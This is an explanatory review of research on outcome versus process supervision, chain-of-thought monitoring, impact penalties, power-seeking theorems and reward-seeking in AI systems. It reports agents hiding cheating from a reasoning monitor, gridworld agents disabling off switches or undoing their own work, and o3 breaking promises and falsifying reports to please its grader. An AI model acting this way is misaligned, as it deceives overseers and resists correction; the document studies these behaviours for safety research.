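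Fan and colleagues tracked three models during training to measure the coupling between outcomes and steps. The correlation between the accuracy of the models' verdicts and the quality of their step checking ranged from 0.78 to 1.00. Any two skills that both improve during training will correlate, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. In a better test, the judge output only labels, with no written reasoning, and its step checking improved by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

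The link was weaker on agent tasks, such as searching for information or calling tools. The judges' average accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points, and one judge got worse on one of the four sets of tasks. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, which may leave no wrong step to find. Even in mathematics, an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly got better at verdicts while its step checking peaked early and then declined.

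Fan and colleagues derive a bound that helps explain both failures. Let $Z$ be the judge's written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true verdict, $R$ what the judge has grasped before it starts writing, and $P_e$ its error rate on verdicts. The information that the reasoning contains about the steps is at least

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the verdict before any reasoning. The second is the uncertainty that comes from wrong verdicts, and the third is the uncertainty that remains when all the step labels are known. Suppose both verdicts are equally likely at the start, so the first term is 1 bit, and the judge errs 10 per cent of the time, so the second is 0.47 bits. If the step labels fully determine the verdict, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about them. If knowing the labels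 would still leave half a bit of uncertainty, as it might on an agent task, the bound falls to 0.03 bits.

However, the bound can never exceed 1 bit, and locating a mistake among ten steps takes about 3.3 bits. A judge could satisfy the bound by learning only to detect that a mistake exists, without locating any, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may have learned roughly that.

None of this shows that training a problem solver on outcomes makes its own reasoning sounder. Fan and colleagues also trained the first Qwen version to solve problems, rewarding it for right answers. Its score on the 2026 AIME competition rose from 53.3 to 55.8 per cent, but its step-checking score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. Outcome labels seem to improve a model's step checking when checking is the task it is trained on.

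### Lucky answers and reliable shortcuts

On harder problems, a much larger share of right answers can rest on unsound reasoning than in the DeepMind experiment. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had graduate students examine solutions to 146 competition problems by two models trained on outcomes, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models answered 80.1 per cent of the problems correctly, but only 49.6 per cent of those right answers rested on sound reasoning. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), they got 13 answers right and justified none of them. One common flaw was assuming that a pattern found in a few small cases continued.

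Those models are old now, but newer ones have the same problem. The experts who graded university-level proofs for *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro had learned the form of graduate-level reasoning but often got the exact logic wrong. Neither study compares its models with similar ones trained on step judgments, so neither shows that outcome rewards caused the flaws.

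There is also a good argument that outcome rewards should reduce such flaws. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and unsound reasoning with probability $\beta$. If a share $p$ of a model's solutions is sound, the average advantages under GRPO in a large group are

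$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, training makes sound reasoning more common, even though nobody has judged it.

The weakness is that $\beta$ averages over all kinds of unsound reasoning. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's solutions are sound and right 90 per cent of the time, 20 per cent guess from a pattern and are right 95 per cent of the time, and the remaining 60 per cent are muddled and right 10 per cent of the time. Unsound solutions are then right about 31 per cent of the time, so the theorem's condition holds. But the average advantage is +0.95 for sound reasoning, +1.05 for pattern guessing and −0.67 for muddled reasoning. Training removes the muddled solutions first. Once almost all the remaining unsound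 solutions are pattern guesses, $\beta$ rises above $\alpha$ and training starts to replace sound reasoning with guessing.

Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall during training, and their experiment gives this some support. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after outcome training, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of $K$ attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning. The trained model solved more problems at every $K$ up to 1,024. When they counted answers alone, the original model caught up at moderately large $K$, apparently through lucky guesses. A smaller language model judged the reasoning, and Guo and colleagues found that such judges often miss flaws, but Wen and colleagues also checked some of the judgments by hand. Their result is compatible with the olympiad findings, because outcome training can make sound reasoning more common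 and still leave half the right answers unjustified.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue for the opposite tendency, that outcome training favours shortcuts. Three assumptions carry their argument:

- On the training problems, the shortcut predicts the reward so well that real reasoning adds nothing.
- The shortcut is much easier to learn than the reasoning.
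- The shortcut can't produce intermediate steps that would pass a check.

The first two make the shortcut the easiest way to get full reward, and the third makes it fail under process supervision. More training data of the same kind doesn't help, because the shortcut works on that data too.

The assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, so what matters is how often they hold. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a case that fits the first two exactly. An agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. A varied set of hard mathematics problems fits these assumptions less well, since it is difficult to think of a trick that solves all of them, and a partial shortcut would still leave some reward that only reasoning can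 earn. The third assumption is the most doubtful for language models, which can settle on an answer first and then write a plausible derivation of it.

Chen and colleagues tested the argument by changing the rules of arithmetic. If addition comes before multiplication, $2 + 3 \times 4$ equals 20 instead of 14. They gave small models 472 problems in their usual form and again with a changed rule stated in the prompt.

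| Model | Supervision | Usual rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Process | 47.8% | 36.8% |

Models trained on outcomes often restated the new rule and then calculated with the old one. The two kinds of supervision gave nearly the same accuracy on ordinary problems, so a developer who tested only those would have missed a difference of up to 30 points.

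The experiment measures flexibility more than soundness, because the "shortcut" here is the normal order of operations, which is correct everywhere else. The paper also doesn't say who or what judged the steps, and those judgments may have contained information that the outcome labels lacked. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may become better at memorizing shortcuts, because accuracy dropped more for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen than for the smaller one. But both kept about 55 per cent of their ordinary accuracy, so the larger model's drop was bigger mostly because its ordinary accuracy was higher.

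### When the proof is the answer

A theorem-proving task may have no final answer to check separately from the reasoning. For such tasks, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model, the verifier, to list a proof's faults and predict its grade. Experts first graded whole proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. If the verifier predicted $s'$ and the experts' grade was $s$, its reward for the prediction was $1 - |s' - s|$.

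This reward depended only on the grade, so the verifier could earn full marks by grading a flawed proof correctly while inventing faults that weren't there. Training a solver only on its answers has the same problem. Shao and colleagues added a second judge to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this judge's score. The second judge's average score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades were no less accurate.

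The verifier's grades then became the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own work, and its total reward was

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self-assessment}}$$

If the model writes a worthless proof and claims it is perfect, it gets 0, but if it accurately explains what is wrong, it gets 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing faults before submitting. With a large search at test time, it fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores.

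In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the human graders with many verifier analyses of each proof. A proof got full marks if no analysis found a real fault. This works well for faults that are merely hard to detect. If each of 64 independent analyses has a 5 per cent chance of detecting a fault, the chance that all of them miss it is less than 4 per cent. But if the verifier can't detect some kind of fault, extra analyses don't help, and the flawed proof is used in training as an example of a good one.

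A proof checker such as Lean doesn't have blind spots of this kind. It tests whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and earlier results, and it rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

Training on that result looks like outcome supervision, because the model gets one reward after it has finished, but Lean checks the steps more thoroughly than any human judge does. Whether this is outcome or process supervision depends on what counts as the output. For the face-mask problem, the output is the number 12, and the steps are the process that led to it. For a theorem, the steps are the output, and the process is the search that found them, including guesses and abandoned attempts. Lean doesn't check the search, so a model that tried lemmas almost at random until one worked would still get full reward for a valid proof.

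Judging steps separately wouldn't be enough for proofs either. *ProofGap* (2026) asked models to fill single gaps in a proof, and also to prove the whole exercise. On exercises about definite and indefinite integrals, five general-purpose models each filled between 72.5 and 92.5 per cent of the gaps within eight attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each proved one of the 40 full exercises, and the other three models proved none. Much of the difficulty was in choosing the right lemmas and combining them, and rewarding only valid steps would do little to help a model learn that.

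### Changing what a model writes

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), published with its step-label experiment, argues that process supervision makes models safer as well as more accurate, because it rewards a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) that people approve of. The main objection is that people can approve of the text without knowing how the model decided. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that written reasoning needn't represent what happens inside the network. Training on the text might therefore change what a model writes more than how it decides.

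OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes training coding agents with a penalty whenever a second model, the monitor, flagged their reasoning as suspect. The agents cheated less and completed more tasks honestly. But they still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the written reasoning no longer revealed the intention. The monitor read only the agents' reasoning and not their actions, so a judge who saw both would have been harder to fool.

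The result doesn't carry over directly to mathematics, where the model may need the text to reach its answer. A long calculation may be impossible unless the model writes down the intermediate results, so training it to write correct ones also changes the answer. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study an extreme case, a synthetic task of following links through a graph that their simple network can't solve without writing out the steps. They prove that rewarding only the final answer leads the network to a correct step-by-step method, provided that the training data include enough easy examples. A decision to cheat on a test needs much less working out, so a model can leave it out of the text and still act on it.

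The changed-rules experiment offers some direct evidence that process supervision can affect a model's decisions, because the models trained on steps gave different answers, not just different explanations. Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activations, which operation a familiar symbol stood for after its meaning had changed. The classifiers could hardly do this for models trained on outcomes, but did much better for models trained on steps when they used activations from the deeper layers. This analysis used one run per model, so it is suggestive at most.

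OpenAI advises developers to avoid strong training pressure on the written reasoning of frontier models, and to be extremely careful even with light pressure. If the raw reasoning is unsuitable for users, a separate model can summarize it. OpenAI's later study, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, is somewhat reassuring, because a model that can't easily control its written reasoning should also be less able to disguise it. But the difficulty models have controlling the text today doesn't show what they would learn under sustained training pressure.

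Developers can also apply that pressure by mistake. In 2026, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, criticized several such incidents. Redwood warns that the affected models may look better behaved than they are, and that later models could inherit misleading reasoning if they are trained on these models' text. It adds that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on readable reasoning.

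A developer can follow OpenAI's advice and still judge reasoning by grading the proof or explanation the model submits, but not its private reasoning. This protects readers of a proof, who need the argument to be valid but don't need to know how the model found it. Grading the submission may still affect the private reasoning, because the same network writes both and habits it learns in one could spread to the other.

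## Side effects and the pursuit of power

The delivery robot broke the vase because its reward depended only on the cup. A state reward that also penalizes a broken vase fixes this, but it gives the robot a reason to stop anyone else from breaking the vase. Suppose a cat has a 60 per cent chance of knocking the vase over during the delivery, and chasing it away takes one step. The extra step lowers the return on the long route from 9 to 8.1, but it avoids a penalty of 5 that would apply 60 per cent of the time, or 3 on average before discounting, so the robot chases the cat. The owner might be pleased with this, but would be less pleased if the same reward led the robot to stop them from throwing the vase away.

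Banning the action "short" gives the robot no reason to interfere with the cat, but it covers only the danger the designer thought of. The robot can still slam the hall door hard enough to shake the vase off its table. A transition reward that penalizes any step on which the vase breaks would cover that case, but it would also penalize the robot when the cat breaks the vase.

The owner objects to damage the robot caused. The robot caused the damage if the vase would have survived had the robot behaved differently, and a record of what happened doesn't show this. Two runs can match step for step, with the vase falling as the robot goes past, even though the vase would have fallen anyway in only one of them. So even a judge that sees the whole trajectory also has to know how things would have gone without the robot.

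### Measuring an agent's impact

An impact penalty makes this comparison automatically, so that the designer doesn't have to list every kind of damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide the penalty into a baseline state $s'$, which represents what would have happened otherwise, and a measure $d$ of how far the actual state deviates from it. The agent then receives

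$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

The weight $\beta$ lets the agent cause damage that the task requires. Breaking the vase gains the robot 1, because the short route returns 10 and the long one 9. Making an omelette might be worth 20, and it requires breaking an egg. If each breakage counts as a deviation of 0.5, any $\beta$ between 2 and 40 protects the vase but permits the omelette. A strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid breaking either the vase or the egg.

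A simple way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But this gives the maximum penalty of 1 for anything irreversible, so once the robot has broken one vase it may as well break a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead, which averages the loss of access over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right)$$

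Here $R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$. It is 1 if the agent is already there, and it shrinks by a discount factor for each step needed.

In an example without discounting, a robot can break three vases but not mend them. While the vases are whole, the robot can reach all eight arrangements of whole and broken vases. Breaking one vase leaves four arrangements within reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking all three raises it to 0.875.

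Under this measure, the penalty grows with the amount of damage, but at a falling rate. In a room with a hundred vases, the penalty for breaking the first would be slightly larger than the combined penalty for breaking the other 99. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. Computing how reachable each state is from every other is also infeasible outside very small environments.

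Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Their method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP):

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the best return the agent could still get on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Suppose the robot could score 10 at arranging flowers in the vase and 6 at clearing the table after doing nothing, but 0 and 8 after breaking the vase. The changes add up to 12, and the scores after doing nothing add up to 16, so with $\lambda = 0.67$ the penalty is $0.67 \times 12/16$, or about 0.5. The penalty counts the gain of 2 as well as the loss of 10, which matters when somebody wants to switch the agent off.

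The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent a side effect in a small test environment. They think this works because the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve others. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves it.

However, the weight $\lambda$ must be chosen carefully. In these tests, reaching the target ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so finishing the task earned $1 - \lambda$, and an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished.

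*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the premise that people mind side effects because they want to use the same environment again. The agent earns extra reward for being able to complete a randomly chosen future task, with more reward if the task would take fewer steps. This reward alone would give the agent a reason to take food away from somebody about to eat it, because some future tasks might involve the food.

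To prevent this, the method gives credit only for tasks that would also have been possible by default. If the agent needs $n$ steps to complete a future task and would have needed $n'$ steps from the baseline state, then in a deterministic environment the credit is

$$\gamma^{\max(n,\, n')}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that could finish a task in two steps, when the default policy would take five, gets $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ rather than $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If the person would have eaten the food, tasks involving it earn nothing, whether or not the agent stops the person from eating it. Krakovna and colleagues say there is an incentive to interfere if some policy earns more from the extra reward than the default policy does when the task reward is set to zero. They prove that their method creates no such incentive in deterministic environments.

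### Choosing what to compare with

The baseline caused more trouble than the measure of deviation. Each of the three obvious baselines can lead to a different kind of bad behaviour.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | Behaviour it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as the agent found it | Preventing changes that would have happened anyway |
| Inaction from the start | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoing the result it was rewarded for |
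| Stepwise inaction | The world if it had skipped its latest action | Neglecting harm that arrives later |

Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting-state baseline in a small grid representing a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its target without touching the dish. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is the behaviour they wanted to avoid, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. An agent penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility, measured from the starting state, scored 0 because it took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

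Comparing with inaction from the start solves this, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this baseline causes a problem in another grid, where the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays whole. With discounted relative reachability, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. It scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. In both grids, an agent penalized against a badly chosen baseline did worse than one with no penalty.

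The stepwise baseline penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent can't avoid a later penalty by undoing the action. But if the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the next comparison, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage, so the agent isn't penalized. The usual fix is to simulate several steps of inaction after each choice and compare the results. Inaction can also be a dangerous default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

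Even the simulated steps can fail. In a later example, an agent has to leave a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, by the same amount whether or not it then closes the door behind it. Once it is outside with the door open, the default outcome is a broken vase, so it has no reason to go back and close the door. Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise baseline in 2018, but by 2020 they recommended comparing with inaction from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

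Neither choice is right in general. Closing the door prevents an accident and putting the vase back on the belt undoes the job, but both bring the world closer to how it would have been without the agent. To distinguish them, the agent has to know which of its effects somebody wanted, and no baseline provides that information.

### How well the penalties work

The 2020 paper reports how many side effects an agent caused per episode in several grids and how often it interfered with the sushi. In the last two grids, the agent has to collect coins without wedging boxes against walls.

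| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes, coins | Three boxes, coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding reversibility fails when the task requires an irreversible action, such as collecting a coin. The future-task method does well whenever the exact calculation fits in memory, but the calculation for a grid with three boxes was too large. The neural network could handle that grid but prevented only about two-thirds of the side effects.

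*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game that is based on Conway's Game of Life and has billions of states. Patterns of living cells evolve on their own, and an agent can disturb them just by coming close. The agents earned rewards for building or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much they disturbed the green cells, which the reward ignored. AUP's penalty used a single auxiliary goal, which a small network derived from images the agent saw while moving at random.

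| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

It is surprising that one nearly arbitrary goal has this much effect, and that the penalty sometimes improved the agent's performance on its own task. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also worked as a kind of reward shaping. A cruder penalty on any change from the starting state often prevented more side effects in the three tasks where nothing changed by itself. In the fourth task, the agent with that penalty wandered and usually earned no reward, as the sushi example suggests it would. The evidence is limited because the researchers tested the agents on the agents' training levels.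 When they raised the penalty's weight far enough, the AUP agent stopped moving.

More recent work tries to set that weight automatically. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts it while the agent runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The method requires a way to recognize undesirable outcomes when they happen. For an agent that edits files, a snapshot of the disk would be an easy baseline to record, but someone would still have to decide which changes counted as damage.

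### Reading preferences from the state of a room

A robot's surroundings may already contain some of the missing information. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually arranged an environment to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a vase is still standing in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been taking care to avoid it.

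If someone who didn't care about the vase had a 20 per cent chance of breaking it each time they crossed the room, it would survive ten crossings only about 11 per cent of the time. Someone who took care would nearly always leave it whole. Finding the vase whole after ten crossings is therefore evidence that the person cares about it, since this is about nine times as likely if they do.

Shah and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. For each candidate reward $\theta$, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories $\tau$ that could have led to the current state $s_0$:

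$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

The method chooses the reward that makes the current state most likely and adds it to the reward the designer wrote. The inferred reward depends only on features of the state, so this is a way of judging outcomes.

The method can recognize effects that people want, which impact penalties can't. In one test, a toy train needed a new battery to keep running. The robot found the train running and one of the two batteries gone. It inferred that somebody wanted the train to run, so it put in the other battery. Relative reachability, an impact penalty, treated using up the battery as damage. In another test, the robot saw apples in a basket near some trees and started harvesting, although its written reward was zero.

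The method failed when the robot knew where the person had started and the vase was far from anywhere they would have walked. The vase would have survived whether or not the person cared about it, so its survival wasn't evidence that they did, and the robot broke it. When the robot had to consider many starting points, some of the possible paths passed the vase, so its survival was evidence that the person cared about it, and the robot left it intact.

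Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to cause interference because it treats the starting state as a guide to what people want. In a test with a moving train, though, the algorithm gave no weight to the train's position, which didn't help explain the observed state. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test didn't involve a permanent loss like that of the sushi.

Shah's algorithm also needed hand-written features and a known model of the environment. Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced both with learned models in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state. It is easier to check whether a skill has been reproduced than whether an algorithm has inferred everything a household wants left intact.

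### How the desire for options depends on what a goal scores

Impact penalties discourage an agent from closing off options. Even without a penalty, an agent may keep options open because they are useful for many goals. The idea that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means is called instrumental convergence, and it is a leading argument for expecting advanced AI systems to seek power. Alexander Turner, who developed AUP, found that the argument's strength depends on what the goal takes as its input.

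A version of his example uses an image of four pixels, all off. An agent can make up to five moves, and on each it flips one pixel or leaves the image alone. If it flips pixel 1 on its first move, it shuts down and the image stays as it is. If it flips pixel 2 first, it has four more moves. For how many goals is it better to flip pixel 2 first than pixel 1?

A goal can assign a utility to each sequence of images, called an observation history. Shutting down leads to one sequence, while staying on leads to $5^4 = 625$, because there are five choices at each of four steps and each choice produces a different next image. If any 626 different utilities are assigned to these sequences in every possible way, the shutdown sequence gets the highest utility in only one of every 626 assignments, so 99.8 per cent of the resulting goals favour staying on.

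Now suppose the reward depends on the current state, meaning the image and whether the agent is running. If the agent remains in its final state forever and maximizes its average reward, only the final state matters. Shutting down leads to one final state and staying on can lead to any of 16, so staying on is better for 16 goals out of 17. Extra moves don't change this, because ten moves allow almost two million image sequences but still only 16 final images.

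The tendency disappears when utility also depends on the agent's own actions. The agent can still choose moves after shutting down, although they no longer affect the image, so each first move leads to 625 different records of actions and images. Each record that begins with pixel 1 can be paired with the one that begins with pixel 2 and continues with the same moves. Swapping the utilities within every pair turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on, and swapping them again turns it back, so the two kinds of goal are equally common.

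| What the utility depends on | Results after shutdown | Results after staying on | Goals that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation history | 1 | 625 | 99.8% |
| Final state | 1 | 16 | 94.1% |
| Actions and observations | 625 | 625 | 50% |

Scoring actions does not make an agent safe. A typical goal in the last row gives its highest score to an arbitrary string of moves, such as "flip 3, wait, flip 1, flip 4". An agent pursuing it would appear to move at random, and nobody would want to build one. A useful goal, such as a tidy room, gives about the same score to every sequence of actions that produces the result. Once the utility no longer depends on the actions, the count returns to 625 against 1.

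Approval-directed agents are a more serious candidate, because their overseers rate actions and those ratings needn't be random. But the symmetry doesn't determine how a particular overseer will rate actions, and an overseer who approves of whatever gets results will often approve of acquiring more resources.

Shuffling utilities is also a strange model of how people choose goals. Turner later studied rewards built from a few features, such as the resources a player holds at the end of the strategy game StarCraft II. If any resource has a positive weight, a well-trained agent gathers it and stays alive, but if all the weights are negative, the agent throws its resources away. Designers seldom write rewards with only negative weights, so agents might gather resources and stay alive more often in practice than a count of all possible weights suggests.

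But the counting argument doesn't always work, because an agent keeps options that it expects to use, and using one can mean giving up the rest. Imagine four rooms in a row, joined by one-way doors leading from the first to the last, with the agent shut down if it enters the last. It keeps the most options by staying in the first room. But if the rewards of the four rooms are in random order, the first is best for only a quarter of goals. For the other three-quarters the agent moves on, and for a quarter of all goals it enters the room that shuts it down.

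Keeping its own options open does not make a robot careful with other people's property. If its reward ignores vases, the robot has no reason to preserve them unless they help it earn reward in some other way.

### Accepting correction

Designers make mistakes, so they need to be able to shut a robot down to fix them. A robot rewarded for deliveries can't make any while it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. A penalty on the action "disable the switch" would discourage the most obvious method, but the robot could still avoid shutdown by hiding.

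AUP penalizes gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, because an agent can gain ability by resisting shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, then disabling the off switch greatly increases the agent's ability to achieve almost every auxiliary goal. A penalty on losses alone would not cover this increase, but a penalty on any change strongly discourages the agent from disabling the switch. It would also discourage hiding to avoid shutdown, even though the designer never listed hiding as something to penalize.

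Turner and colleagues tested this in a grid where an agent had two steps to disable an off-switch before it was shut down. The best available result was to leave the switch alone and therefore miss the target, and the full version of AUP did this. A version that counted only losses disabled the switch, as did relative reachability. The full version was the only method they tested that behaved well in all five grids.

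The comparison also has to cover enough future steps. A simpler AUP agent, which compared each action with only one step of inaction, disabled the switch too. After waiting one step, it could still disable the switch on the next, so waiting and disabling the switch immediately were almost equally good for the auxiliary goals. In a simplified calculation with the experiment's discount rate of 0.996, the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, while comparing with shutdown gives $1/(1-0.996) = 250$.

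Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing every change may also discourage an agent from making changes people want. For example, an agent that builds a bridge greatly increases what anyone can do afterwards, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) would penalize the agent for that increase.

### What the theorems leave out

A preference for staying on in a world of four pixels is a long way from a threat to humanity. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that people often run together:

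- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but Thorstad argues that the theorems mostly support weaker ones, such as that agents will avoid shutdown.

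His other objections concern the theorems' assumptions. They treat agents as clever enough to overcome human opposition, yet model their thinking as simple reinforcement learning. They assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents, although we want to know what will happen when designers use their judgment. Some of the threats they describe may have easy technical fixes. The theorems also leave out moral understanding, even though current systems can reproduce many human moral judgments.

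The point about designers seems the strongest. Counting shuffled goals shows at most that a carelessly chosen goal would probably favour staying on. Turner's work on features helps but doesn't establish how far a real agent would go. The complaint about simple reinforcement learning is less convincing, because the counting argument concerns which choices best serve a goal, not how the agent finds them. Turner has also extended the result to agents that settle for a good enough outcome and to some training processes that can produce agents with many different goals.

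Moral understanding may not help much either if it doesn't affect what a system does. In the o3 tests by Højmark and colleagues, for example, a late version of the model sometimes wrote that breaking its promise would be "explicit deception" and then broke it. This small example doesn't show that such a model would seize power.

Philosophers still disagree about how much of the original argument holds. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory to formalize the claim and finds "at least an element of truth" in it, but thinks it may have limited use for prediction. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) concludes that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe.

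### Whether a trained system pursues its reward

All of this treats the reward as the agent's goal. Turner came to think this is usually a mistake, and argued in 2022 that reward is better understood as a signal that changes the agent. If a robot gets a reward after putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so. Those computations are probably about rubbish and bins, so the robot may come to care about clearing rubbish and not about the reward itself. It could even avoid pressing its own reward button because it understands that doing so would change its behaviour, and it wants the rubbish cleared.

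He doesn't deny that some systems pursue reward, which he defines as reliably preferring to get the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. He claims that training doesn't automatically produce such systems. Some theorems show that learning converges on the highest-reward policy, but they assume the system tries every action again and again, which a real robot would not survive.

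His argument mainly covers policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, notes that the writer Gwern disagreed with him, holding that many kinds of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward. The disagreement is smaller for agents that plan by calculating future reward, such as the AUP agents that used a model of their grid. These agents include an impact penalty in the calculation each time they choose an action. For a language model trained by policy gradients, the same penalty would only influence which habits the model acquired, and those habits might not extend to a new kind of damage.

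Højmark and colleagues provide the most direct evidence so far on whether such models seek reward. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Like Turner, they accept that a model can earn high rewards without representing the concept of reward, so high scores alone aren't evidence of reward-seeking.

Their coding tests, like the promise test, used invented documents to give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader. Each set of documents also gave another party, such as the users, the reverse preference. If $R$ is how often the model uses style $f$, the effect of the grader $G$ compared with another party $D$ is

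$$R(G \text{ prefers } f,\; D \text{ prefers not } f) - R(G \text{ prefers not } f,\; D \text{ prefers } f)$$

If a model writes single quotes 80 per cent of the time in the first case and 30 per cent in the second, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The researchers first tried describing only one party's preference, but the models assumed the other parties would agree.

The change in o3's promise-keeping during training also appeared in a second test, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed. On coding style, the model shifted towards the grader whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little change, which makes it less likely that the later model had simply become better at absorbing documents.

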